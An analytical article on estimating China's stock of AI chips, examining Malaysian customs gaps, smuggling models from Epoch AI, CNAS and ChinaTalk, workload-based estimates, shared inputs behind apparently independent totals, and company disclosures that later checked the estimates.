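Two seizures in Malaysia show how mislabeled servers can drop out of the export records. In June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" and bound for another Asian destination (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October, Malaysia reported intercepting a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Both shipments came too late to be part of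 the 2024–25 gap, and together they are worth less than 1% of it.

### From dollars to chips

Customs values have to be divided by a price to give a number of chips. The June seizure was worth about 13 million US dollars, or $180,000 per server. If each server held eight chips, that is about $23,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Megaspeed's imports averaged about $34,000 per chip, the smuggled chips in the Financial Times' reporting about $42,000, and some buyers in 2024 paid $50,000 per H100. The $3.2 billion gap would then represent:

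- at $23,000, about 139,000 chips
- at $34,000, about 94,000
- at $42,000, about 76,000
- at $50,000, 64,000

The low end is 64,000 H100e, which assumes every chip was an H100. At Epoch AI's valuation of the Supermicro servers, many of which held faster B200s, $3.2 billion would correspond to about 180,000 H100e. Importers who understated their prices to save tax would have brought in more chips for the same recorded value.

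Even 180,000 H100e is well below 290,000, the lower limit of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025. If that estimate is right, most of the chips came through other countries, or entered China under other labels or undeclared. The gap may also include known cases, so adding the two could count the same chips twice. Megaspeed's 50,000 disputed chips would be worth about $1.7 billion at the company's average import price. If they went from Malaysia to China, they could account for half of the gap.

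### Innocent explanations for the Malaysian gap

Valuation is the easiest explanation to rule out. Countries usually exclude freight and insurance from the value of exports but include them in the value of imports, a convention that the World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* page follows. This normally makes import figures a little higher, but freight and insurance would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers to turn $0.6 billion into $3.8 billion.

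Product codes are a more serious problem. Customs offices classify goods with six-digit codes from the worldwide Harmonized System, and none of the codes is reserved for AI hardware. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) identifies three codes that cover most AI hardware and finds that the United States and Taiwan file the same shipments under different ones. The table adds up monthly figures for January 2024 to July 2025 from the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*.

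| Code | Typical AI goods | US record of imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's record of exports to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Complete servers | $43.5 billion | $35.0 billion |
| 8471.80 | Boards that carry several AI chips | $15.5 billion | $64.5 billion |
| 8473.30 | Graphics cards and parts | $48.0 billion | $16.4 billion |
| All three | | $107.0 billion | $116.0 billion |

The two records differ by a factor of four for the boards, though smuggling doesn't explain the gap, and by only 8% for all three codes combined. A sixfold gap in a single code is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, but the same gap in the combined total would be strong evidence.

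But adding the codes together can hide some smuggling. The servers seized in June traveled as "computer components", which would probably put them under the code for parts. If smugglers regularly declared servers this way, the three-code totals would balance despite the illegal trade. Declaring a server as an electric component moves it out of all three codes, so that kind of fraud would still show up.

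Goods can also reach China through a third country. Importing countries normally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, which resells them to China. China would record an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia would record an export to Singapore. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, points out that trade through Hong Kong causes the same mismatch because UN trade data list Hong Kong separately from China.

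Malaysia makes enough servers for this to matter. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and Supermicro's new capacity there, which began shipping in late 2024, can produce up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce. If a rack of ordinary servers costs $100,000, seven months of output at full capacity would be worth more than the whole gap. The number of racks that went to China is unknown, but Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong would limit how much of the gap they could explain.

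The same recording rule could also make the gap too small. A Taiwanese server smuggled through Malaysia and honestly declared on arrival would count as an import from Taiwan, so it wouldn't be in the $3.8 billion.

There were certainly enough chips. Taiwan's records show $1.12 billion worth of GPUs (the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI) going to Malaysia in January 2025 and $2.74 billion in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. The shipments in those two months alone exceed the two-year gap. But Malaysia was also building large data centers, which needed the same hardware.

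Smuggling probably accounts for a good part of the $3.2 billion, given the seizures and the Megaspeed investigation, but the two national totals can't show how much. Juniewicz's wording, "consistent with", is about as strong as the evidence allows. Knowing when the gap grew would help. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025, which gave smugglers a new reason to lie to its customs officers. A gap that widened after that would point to smuggling more clearly than one that was already as large in 2024.

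Records of individual shipments would be better still. In November, a deputy minister told Malaysia's parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). American licensing may also produce better records, since new BIS rules require licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*.

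### The AI Chip Imports explorer

Epoch AI also uses customs records on a much larger scale. Its AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, combines them with data on domestic production to estimate where the world's AI chips ended up. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Customs records cover only chips that cross a border, so the counts of Ascends and other chips that China makes for itself have to come from the production data.

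Raw customs totals are very different from those shares. In the Federal Reserve's data for 2024, China and Hong Kong imported $98 billion of goods under the three codes, a quarter of the world's total, and the United States imported about a third. Nvidia's H20 sales in China that year were about $12 billion, and smuggled chips would add perhaps $6 billion at Megaspeed's average price. More than four fifths of the $98 billion must therefore have been something else, such as ordinary servers, computer parts and goods that customs counted both in Hong Kong and on the mainland.

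Using a narrower code doesn't solve the problem. The United States has a ten-digit code for GPUs, but imports under it are far smaller than Nvidia's production in Taiwan would suggest. De Soyres and colleagues think most GPUs arrive inside graphics cards and servers and so fall under other codes. AEI found the same problem for chips of all kinds. The United States would have to import about 15% of the world's chips to cover its own use, but its records show only 3%.

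An estimate based on customs records depends on what share of each customs code the analyst assigns to AI and how much computing power each dollar buys. The analyst also has to avoid counting the same hardware twice, because a board may go from Taiwan to Mexico for assembly before the finished server goes to the United States.

Other data give a similar share for China. Epoch AI's ownership count and smuggling estimate, plus the smaller Chinese chipmakers in ChinaTalk's count, add up to about 9%. ChinaTalk uses 20 million H100e as the world's stock, and 10% of that would be 2 million, which is within the 1.8 to 2.1 million range for chips in China.

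The agreement is encouraging, but customs records can test the estimates for only about half of China's computing power. The other half comes from domestic chips, for which the explorer relies on production estimates like the ones it would be checking. Rounding also matters, because half a percentage point of the world's stock is 100,000 H100e.

An import-based share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and restricted chips that arrive under a false label. The Malaysian servers would count as Chinese under China's import records but as Malaysian under Malaysia's export records. Because the servers amount to 180,000 H100e, the choice of records would change China's share by almost one percentage point. How analysts count chips in Hong Kong could matter even more in 2026, because about 600,000 H200s are reportedly in storage there.

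### Fifty-six chips and fifty shipments

Procurement contracts and shipping records can identify individual chips, though only a few. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

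The university purchases average about $30,000 per chip, and at that price the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips. The purchases and shipments together make roughly 500 chips, or 0.1% of the 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one eight-chip server.

The method over-represents small purchases by public bodies, because Chinese universities publish tenders and contracts while companies like ByteDance don't have to publish what they buy. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists some typical cases, including two that involve too few chips to train a leading AI model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards to help run a container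 terminal remotely.

Even public buyers are hard to find. Restricted chips are often bought through large contracts that cover many products, and C4ADS counted only the chips that a document named explicitly. Earlier searches also found little. In 2024, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) found six shipments of A100s and H100s in trade records, worth $642,060 in total.

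Such a count gives a minimum for the total, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. To estimate the total from that minimum, an analyst needs a detection rate, as in Epoch AI's diversion model. If 500 chips were counted, a 1% rate would imply a total of 50,000, and a 0.1% rate would imply 500,000. The documents give no basis for choosing between these rates. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with the researcher Jacob Feldgoise, describes the same problem for prosecutions and news reports, but the range of plausible rates is much wider for document counts.

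Finding only 56 chips is equally weak evidence that few chips are smuggled. The large schemes in the smuggling models sold chips by the thousand to commercial buyers, whose contracts this search would have missed.

### Working backward from AI workloads

ChinaTalk's companion article lists the AI work that Chinese companies and agencies do, estimates how many chips that work requires, and then allows for idle chips. It uses no shipping or sales records.

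It starts with inference, which it estimates would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business customers who send requests to AI models through software account for about 50,000 of those, the largest single category. ChinaTalk based that number on OpenAI's report that around 200 organizations used more than a trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) in a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour:

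- 200 × 1 trillion + 9,000 × 10 billion = 290 trillion tokens
- 290 trillion ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 363 million H100e-hours
- 363 million ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 41,000 H100e

ChinaTalk then added rough allowances for Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others, and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of the American total. Its estimate of 50,000 for China implies an American total of 125,000. That is three times the OpenAI figure, so most of the American total rests on judgment. ChinaTalk thinks the Chinese number could be between 20,000 and 70,000. It is least confident about the 45,000 H100e it allows for surveillance, military and industrial uses, which leave little public evidence.

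Chips that serve users are also idle some of the time, for example at night. ChinaTalk assumes 55% of them are busy at a given moment, so 237,000 busy chips require 431,000 installed ones.

For training, ChinaTalk starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raises them by half, on the view that Chinese labs underreport. It then estimates how many training runs other developers do and reaches a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% utilization, each provides 2,336 hours, so training requires 128,000 H100e. Training and inference together need about 558,000 H100e, which ChinaTalk treats as the minimum China could have installed.

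The last step divides this minimum by 20%, ChinaTalk's central assumption for the share of China's whole fleet in use at any moment. ChinaTalk bases the figure on conversations and the range that others commonly propose, and considers 10% to 30% plausible:

- at 10%, 558,000 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 5.6 million H100e
- at 20%, 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million
- at 30%, 558,000 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 1.9 million

Four fifths of the final total is therefore chips that no workload on the list requires. Dividing by utilization also makes the total more sensitive to errors when utilization is low. ChinaTalk says that one percentage point of utilization changes the total by about 186,000 H100e, but this is an average over the range. Raising utilization from 10% to 11% lowers the total by about 500,000, while raising it from 29% to 30% lowers it by only 64,000.

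### Idle time counted twice

This last division counts idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines fleet utilization as the share of all chips that are doing anything at a given moment, so dividing by 20% makes sense only for the number of chips active at a given moment. The 558,000 is larger than that number, because it already includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are unused for eight months of the year.

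To match the definition, the division should start from the number of chips at work. Inference uses 237,000 chips and training uses 298 million chip-hours a year, or 34,000 chips on average, for a total of 271,000.

| Share of the fleet in use | ChinaTalk's method (558,000) | Chips at work (271,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e | 2.7 million H100e |
| 20% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
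| 30% | 1.9 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e |

With its own central assumption, ChinaTalk's workload estimate would be 1.4 million H100e, half of what it published.

ChinaTalk's method could be defended by reading the 20% as the share of chips that are installed and in service, with normal idle time included, but that would mean four out of five Chinese AI chips were in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. That is hard to believe when buyers were paying well above list price for smuggled chips. With a three-month delay before installation, about 83% would be in service, and dividing 558,000 by 83% gives only about 670,000 H100e, far below any supply count. The list of workloads probably omits a great deal, or Chinese chips do much less useful work than their ratings imply.

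### Whether the match with the supply count is evidence

ChinaTalk's two articles reached nearly the same total, 2.8 million H100e. The analysts didn't share their numbers until both had finished, so neither copied the other's total. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both could still be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

The workload method could have matched any supply count from 1.9 to 5.6 million, though, depending on the utilization assumed between 10% and 30%. That range covers most of the supply count's interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The close match comes from assuming 20% utilization, which has little evidence behind it.

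The two totals may not cover the same chips. The supply count includes 1,026,000 H100e that Chinese companies use in other countries. The workload article describes its result as China's chip stock and defines utilization as a share of every chip China has purchased, which would exclude rented chips. If so, the workload estimate should be compared with the 1.8 million H100e inside China, and it is more than 50% higher. The two would match at a utilization of 31%, just outside ChinaTalk's range.

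The list of workloads doesn't separate work done in China from work done abroad. If the estimate includes work on rented chips, 2.8 million is the right total to compare it with, but 20% becomes very hard to defend, because companies normally rent capacity they intend to use. Even if every chip in China were idle and all 271,000 H100e of work ran abroad, the rented chips would be busy only 26% of the time. Either Chinese companies rent far fewer chips than the supply count assumes, or they do far more work than the list includes.

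Growth in 2026 makes it harder to defend the assumption that only 20% of the fleet is in service. ChinaTalk reports that global use of AI, measured in tokens, has grown about fivefold a year. It calculated that the same growth in Chinese inference would require about 11 million H100e by the end of 2026, while IFP's October estimate of the stock, including remote access, was 4.6 million. At ChinaTalk's assumed efficiency, about half of that stock would have to be in service to handle a fivefold increase, two and a half times the original 20%. More efficient models and software could have absorbed some of the growth, but then ChinaTalk would have been wrong to hold the number of tokens per chip constant.

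## Shared inputs behind separately published estimates

The estimators took many of their numbers from each other, so the agreement between their published estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's combined totals for lawful imports and Huawei's chips differ by only a few percent, and the smuggling models' chip counts are within about 30% of each other.

### Who takes which number from whom

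| Input | Where it comes from | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful Nvidia and AMD imports | Company accounts and press reports of prices | Epoch AI; ChinaTalk, from Epoch AI |
| 650,000 Ascend 910Cs | Patel and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | Epoch AI; ChinaTalk, from Epoch AI |
| 600,000 Ascend 910Bs | SemiAnalysis, Bernstein and 36kr | Epoch AI; ChinaTalk, from Epoch AI |
| About 1 million H20s shipped in 2024 | Analysts quoted by Reuters | Epoch AI, for the price; Grunewald and Fist, for the size of the lawful supply |
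| 38–150 dealers in 2024 | The Wall Street Journal and Grunewald and Fist's own search | Grunewald and Fist; Epoch AI; ChinaTalk, through the CNAS total |
| 204–12,000 chips per dealer per year | The Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and The Information | The same three |
| $1 billion of chips smuggled in mid-2025 | The Financial Times | Epoch AI; ChinaTalk |
| The $2.5 billion Supermicro case | US indictment | Epoch AI; ChinaTalk |
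| Method of converting chips to H100e | Epoch AI, from manufacturers' specifications | Epoch AI; ChinaTalk |

ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.8 million H100e in China, and about 1.3 million of that comes from other organizations' estimates. Epoch AI supplied the figures for lawful imports (460,000) and Huawei (701,000), and CNAS supplied the figure for chips smuggled in 2024 (140,000). Another 312,000 comes from a simulation that ChinaTalk modeled on the CNAS one. ChinaTalk itself compiled only the count for smaller Chinese makers, which is 204,000, or 11% of the total.

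Epoch AI's counts of Huawei's 910C follow SemiAnalysis. It uses 50,000 for 2024, a year for which only SemiAnalysis had an estimate, and 600,000 for 2025. ChinaTalk's 650,000 is the sum of the two. If Bernstein's 2025 estimate of 350,000 of each chip was right, Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's totals would both be about 140,000 H100e too high, even though they agree with each other.

### One order in four estimates

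The 2024 smuggling figures depend heavily on three newspaper investigations published within six weeks, by The Wall Street Journal on July 2, 2024, The New York Times on August 4 and The Information on August 12. The Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips, and the Journal found about 70 sellers. The similar counts give some reassurance about the number of visible dealers, but both would miss dealers who don't advertise.

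Several estimates draw on a single report of an order from that summer. In *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, Liu described an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. Grunewald and Fist used that 2,400-chip deal, among others, to justify a high ceiling on sales per dealer. Epoch AI reused the ceiling in its resale model and also entered the order in its diversion database, under the broker's name, William. ChinaTalk relied on the order indirectly, through the CNAS total for 2024.

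Counting the same case twice has little effect, because the five cases that appear in both of Epoch AI's evidence tables amount to about 9,200 H100e, or 3% of the computing power in its diversion database. The ranges matter more, because if reporters heard mostly about unusually large deals, their upper limit is too high in every estimate that uses it.

The 2025 estimates also share evidence. The Supermicro indictment accounts for half of the computing power in Epoch AI's diversion database, and it raised ChinaTalk's median by 30%. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk also both adjusted their inputs for the Financial Times investigation, which may describe some of the same servers as the indictment. Epoch AI notes that the newspaper repeatedly named Supermicro as a popular brand on the black market, and that nobody can tell how many of the Supermicro servers sold there came through the scheme in the indictment.

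### Assumptions the models share

All three smuggling models assume that most smuggled chips pass through dealers. Epoch AI puts the share at 82%, partly because every known diversion case involved middlemen. But reporters would have difficulty finding a company that quietly arranges its own imports, so such cases would be missing from the record whether they were rare or common. If the share were 57%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the resale median would rise from 700,000 to about 1 million H100e. Grunewald and Fist gave the dealer route a 95% chance of mattering in 2024, citing the overwhelming focus of public reporting on it.

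The models also assume that reported cases resemble unreported ones, and there is already some evidence against this. In the 2024 reporting, the typical smuggler was a broker selling hundreds or a few thousand chips. By 2026, nine tenths of the computing power in known cases was in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, in which a Southeast Asian company allegedly bought servers in bulk. That looks more like the cloud-company route, which Grunewald and Fist had given only a 20% chance of being important in 2024. The trade may have changed, or reporters may have found the smaller sellers first because those sellers advertise.

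The last shared assumption, that peak specifications measure capacity, affects Chinese-made chips most. If DeepSeek's lower figure for the 910C is right, Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's totals are too high by the same amount, so comparing them could not reveal the error.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two estimates have errors with the same variance, σ², and the errors have a correlation of r. If each error is partly shared and partly the estimator's own, r is the shared part's fraction of the variance. Averaging the two estimates gives a variance of:

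- (σ² + σ² + 2rσ²) ÷ 4 = σ² × (1 + r)/2

If the errors in two estimates each have variance σ² and their correlation is r, averaging the estimates leaves a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the original variance. The gap between the two estimates has a variance of 2σ²(1 − r), which shrinks as r rises.

| Correlation r | Variance left after averaging | Interval width, compared with one estimate | Typical gap between the two |
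|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 71% | 1.41σ |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | 1.00σ |
| 0.9 | 95% | 97% | 0.45σ |

If the errors in two equally precise estimates have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the estimates reduces the variance by only 5% compared with using one alone. Yet the two will usually be closer to each other than either is to the truth.

Averaging more estimates of the same kind doesn't reduce the error much. If the errors of n estimates have pairwise correlation r, the fraction of a single estimate's error variance left in their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which never falls below r. At r = 0.5, ten estimates leave 55% of the variance, and a thousand leave about 50%.

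The CNAS and Epoch AI medians for smuggling in 2024 are only 24% apart, which is closer than independent estimates with such wide intervals would usually be. If the errors were independent, lognormal and as large as the intervals imply, the medians would typically differ by a factor of three or four, and they would come within 24% of each other only about 13% of the time. The agreement could be luck, but it is more likely due to the dealer ranges that both estimates use.

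### What averaging did to Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI combined its diversion and resale models by averaging their draws, with more weight on diversion. The median is 530,000 H100e in the diversion model and 700,000 in the resale model. The midpoint of these medians is 615,000, and an average with 60% of the weight on diversion would be just under 600,000. The combined median is 660,000, which is higher than both of these averages.

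Epoch AI explains that this happens because both distributions have long upper tails. If the diversion model produces its median in a run and the resale model produces its upper limit of 2.3 million, the average, with a 60% weight on diversion, is about 1.24 million, or 640,000 above the weighted midpoint. If the resale model instead produces its lower limit of 230,000, the average is 410,000, only about 190,000 below the midpoint. The increase in the median therefore comes from the averaging, not from new evidence about smuggling. Averaging the logarithms of the draws would have given about 590,000.

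Combining the models also narrowed the interval. The upper limit is about nine times the lower limit in the diversion model and ten times in the resale model, but five and a half times in the combined estimate. Whether this narrowing is justified depends on the correlation between the two models' draws. The table shows what averaging would give if both models were lognormal with the published medians and intervals, using a 60% weight on diversion and measuring the correlation between the logarithms of the draws.

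| Correlation | Combined median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.5 million |
| 0.5 | 630,000 | 240,000–1.7 million |
| 0.9 | 610,000 | 200,000–1.8 million |
| 1 | 600,000 | 200,000–1.9 million |

The published result, 660,000 with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, is very close to the first row, so Epoch AI seems to have treated the two models' errors as independent.

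If both models relied entirely on the same reporting, the last row would be correct. The second model would add almost nothing, and the lower limit would drop by nearly a third. The median would fall by 60,000, which is more than a quarter of the gap between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's smuggling estimates.

The real correlation is probably well below that. Supermicro and Megaspeed dominate the diversion model but have little to do with the dealer ranges, and the resale model has no detection rate. Still, anything that misleads journalists about the size of the trade is likely to push both models in the same direction. A correlation between 0 and 0.5 seems plausible, so the interval is only somewhat too narrow.

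Averaging draws suits two noisy measurements of the same thing, but if the doubt is about which model to believe, it makes more sense to pick one of the two at random in each run. With the same weights, that gives a median of about 590,000 and an interval of 190,000 to 1.9 million.

### The case for the estimators

Borrowing is often the right decision. An analyst who ignored SemiAnalysis's Huawei count to stay independent would have to use a less detailed one, and the total would probably be worse. Borrowing becomes a problem when readers count the original and the copy as two pieces of evidence.

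The estimators have also made the borrowing easy to trace. CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI all link to their code. Epoch AI acknowledges that the CNAS model strongly inspired its resale model, and Grunewald and Fist call their own result an extrapolation of known cases. In the notes to its ownership data, Epoch AI warns readers who compare intervals that the uncertainties may be correlated, and says its work is no substitute for proprietary industry research. SemiAnalysis's estimates are harder to check. Patel and colleagues explain the die and memory supplies behind their forecast, but they describe the shipment counts only as their own data, in an article for paying subscribers.

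The smuggling intervals are wide enough that a moderate correlation doesn't make them useless. Epoch AI also asked its rivals for comments, and its acknowledgements thank Grunewald, Fist, and Aqib Zakaria, who wrote ChinaTalk's supply count. This kind of review catches mistakes, but it can also lead everyone toward the same assumptions.

Some of the caution is lost when the numbers are repeated. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later said that the supply and workload methods had converged on roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e. That range is one tenth as wide as the supply count's 90% interval. It shows only how close two central estimates were, but a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty in the total.

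### Which pairs are closest to independent

ChinaTalk's supply count and its workload estimate share the fewest inputs of any two national totals. But independence is only useful if both estimates are reasonably precise, and the assumed utilization makes the workload estimate too uncertain to narrow the supply count's interval much.

The best candidates for independent estimates of Huawei's chips are SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 for 2025 and IDC's 812,000. SemiAnalysis published its figure in September 2025, so part of it was a forecast, while IDC reported shipments for the full year. If IDC collected its own data, the agreement between the two is good support for the largest single component of China's stock. However, IDC's Nvidia count for the same year is hard to explain, which makes that support less convincing.

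Customs records offer the most independent check on smuggling because officials compile them without relying on journalists or prosecutors. However, the Malaysian gap may overlap with the Megaspeed case. The procurement and shipping documents that C4ADS collected are also separate evidence, but they cover only about 500 chips. The C4ADS investigation also examines who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny, a description that fits Megaspeed.

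As far as anyone can tell, China's official figure of 1.59 million petaflops does not draw on any of these analysts' work. If the government confirmed that it measured the figure at 16 bits, the rough match with ChinaTalk's count of chips in China would be the most informative agreement between any of the estimates. It would still be weak evidence about hidden chips, because a government that wanted to conceal part of its stock could omit those chips from its statistics as well as its declaration.

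## Estimates that later evidence corrected

A company that makes or installs chips usually knows how many it has handled, so its count is a better check on an estimate than a second estimate, which may agree only because it shares inputs with the first. Nvidia, Amazon and the Chinese designer Cambricon have each published counts that analysts had tried to estimate, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares several of these with its own figures. Nobody has published such a count for smuggled chips, so although estimates of smuggling have changed enormously since 2023, the newer ones could be further from the truth than the estimates they replaced.

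| Estimate | Estimated | Disclosed | Error | Stated interval held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Nvidia Hoppers outside China to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high | None given with the total |
| Epoch AI, Nvidia Blackwells, same scope | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low | None given with the total |
| Epoch AI, first estimate of Amazon Trainium2s | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.8 times the true number | None given with the total |
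| Epoch AI, later Trainium2 model | 1.9 million (1.3–2.7 million) | 1.4 million | 36% too high | Yes, but not a blind test |
| IDC, Cambricon chips in 2025 | 116,000 | about 110,000 | 5% too high | None given |
| ChinaTalk, Cambricon chips in all years | 170,000 | about 135,000 for 2024 and 2025 | Up to 26% too high | None given for Cambricon |

The last column contains no clean test of a 90% interval that an estimator fixed in advance, so the table can't show whether such intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. It does give some idea of how large the errors in the central figures tend to be.

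### Nvidia's count of its own chips

In late 2025, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang presented a slide showing that the company had sold 4 million Hoppers (H100s and H200s) for $100 billion. The slide also showed 6 million Blackwells. Both figures excluded China. According to small print on the slide, Nvidia was counting each of the two dies in a Blackwell package as a GPU, so the usual count is 3 million. Anyone who missed the small print would have concluded that Epoch AI had overlooked more than half of the Blackwells.

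The Hopper result looks better than it should, because Epoch AI raised its assumed prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's announcement. Its model attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hoppers, and the count depends heavily on the price:

- at $30,000 each, 4.2 million chips
- at $25,000, the average that Huang's figures imply, 5.0 million
- at $24,000, the average price that SemiAnalysis listed in 2024, about 5.3 million

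An analyst who had relied on SemiAnalysis's price before the announcement would have overestimated the number of Hoppers by about 30%.

Blackwell is a fairer test, since Epoch AI doesn't mention adjusting those prices to fit. The true shortfall may be larger than 15%, because a chief executive who rounds a sales figure will normally round it down. Price alone doesn't easily explain the shortfall, because the average B200 would have to cost about $31,500, below Epoch AI's range of $33,000 to $42,000.

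A mistake in dividing revenue between Hopper and Blackwell would explain both errors. At the model's prices, the missing 460,000 Blackwells would have brought in about $18 billion. Moving that amount from Hopper to Blackwell leaves $108 billion in Hopper revenue, much closer to Huang's $100 billion, and 4 million Hoppers would then have cost a plausible $27,000 each. Epoch AI considers this possible but notes that Nvidia's comments to investors about the split were fairly specific.

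Errors of this kind partly cancel. Epoch AI's total for both generations is 6.84 million chips, 2% below Nvidia's 7 million. Measured in H100e, the total is about 7% too low, because the estimate undercounts Blackwells and each Blackwell counts as two and a half Hoppers.

Huang left out China, so none of this directly tests the count there, but Epoch AI uses the same revenue method for China. If ChinaTalk's figure of 460,000 H100e for lawful imports were off by 15%, the error would be 69,000 H100e, less than 4% of the chips in China.

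### Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon designs an AI chip called Trainium2, which has about two thirds of an H100's arithmetic speed. Amazon mostly uses the chips in its own data centers and rents out access to them, so Epoch AI couldn't estimate their number by dividing sales revenue by price. It started instead from two large sites that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Epoch AI now estimates from satellite images and Amazon's statements that the two sites held about 1 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025.

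To estimate the total from the two sites, Epoch AI needed to know what share of all Trainium2s they held. Its first published estimate, in early January 2026, was 2.5 million. On February 5, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed".

If the count for the two sites is right, they held about 74% of all Trainium2s, not the 41% implied by a total of 2.5 million. The large error came from the part of the fleet that Epoch AI couldn't observe.

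The later model breaks the share into two steps. It assumes that the sites held 70–85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2s. Multiplying the upper limits gives a maximum share of 77%, and the true share was close to that. This is why the disclosed 1.4 million falls near the bottom of the model's range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. "Landed" could mean delivered or in operation, and the announcement came five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests allowing about 10% for these ambiguities, which is far too little to reconcile the first estimate with the disclosed figure.

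The diversion model for smuggled chips also depends on a guess at the visible share of the total. Epoch AI had several clues to that share for Trainium2, including Amazon's comments on revenue growth and SemiAnalysis's reporting on Anthropic, but it has much less evidence for smuggling. If the detection rate were also 1.8 times the assumed value, or 45% instead of 25%, the rough diversion estimate would fall from 610,000 to about 340,000 H100e. The Trainium2 case shows that analysts can easily overestimate what they can't see, though one case doesn't show that they usually do.

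A forecast from the bank Morgan Stanley did better, a year earlier. In February 2025 it used TSMC's allocation of packaging capacity to predict that 1.1 million Trainium2s would be made that year. SemiAnalysis's production chart puts output in 2025 at about four times that of 2024, so the two years together come to:

- 1.1 million + 1.1 million ÷ 4 ≈ 1.38 million

That is within 2% of Amazon's number. The close match was partly luck, since chips leave the packaging plant well before they reach a data center. Still, the result is encouraging for estimates based on a scarce manufacturing input, an approach analysts also use for Huawei. Huawei's chips are harder to estimate because analysts know less about SMIC's output than about TSMC's.

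Amazon's announcement did not settle another disagreement, over how many of its older AI chips the company made in 2024. SemiAnalysis's chart implies about 200,000, while a total from the research firm Omdia implies about 1 million. This fivefold gap matters little for computing power, because each older chip has only about 30% of a Trainium2's speed.

### Cambricon's annual report

Cambricon is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and must publish audited accounts. Its report for 2025 gives sales of 117,436 units across all product lines. Some of these were small, cheap chips for devices outside data centers, so Epoch AI estimates their number and subtracts it. These chips sold for an average of about 471 yuan each in 2024. At that price, their 2025 revenue of 3.39 million yuan corresponds to about 7,200 chips, which leaves roughly 110,000 units of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main data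 center chip.

Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 25,000 Siyuan 590 chips in 2024. It derives this from the report's statement that production grew by 410% in 2025, assuming that every chip Cambricon made in 2024 was a Siyuan 590 sold that year. The assumption is shaky, but other evidence supports the estimate. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 of the chips in 2024. That would be 80% of the estimated total, close to the 79% of Cambricon's revenue that came from its largest customer, which many observers believe to be ByteDance.

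IDC counted 116,000 Cambricon chips for 2025, according to the Reuters story that Khaleej Times carried. That is 5% above Epoch AI's figure for data center chips and 1% below Cambricon's total for all products, so IDC may have included the small chips. If IDC saw Cambricon's annual report before it finished counting, the close match isn't evidence that its count was accurate. If it hadn't seen the report, the match gives some reason to trust IDC's figure of 812,000 for Huawei, despite the strange Nvidia figure in the same data. Huawei has published no unit count to check that figure against.

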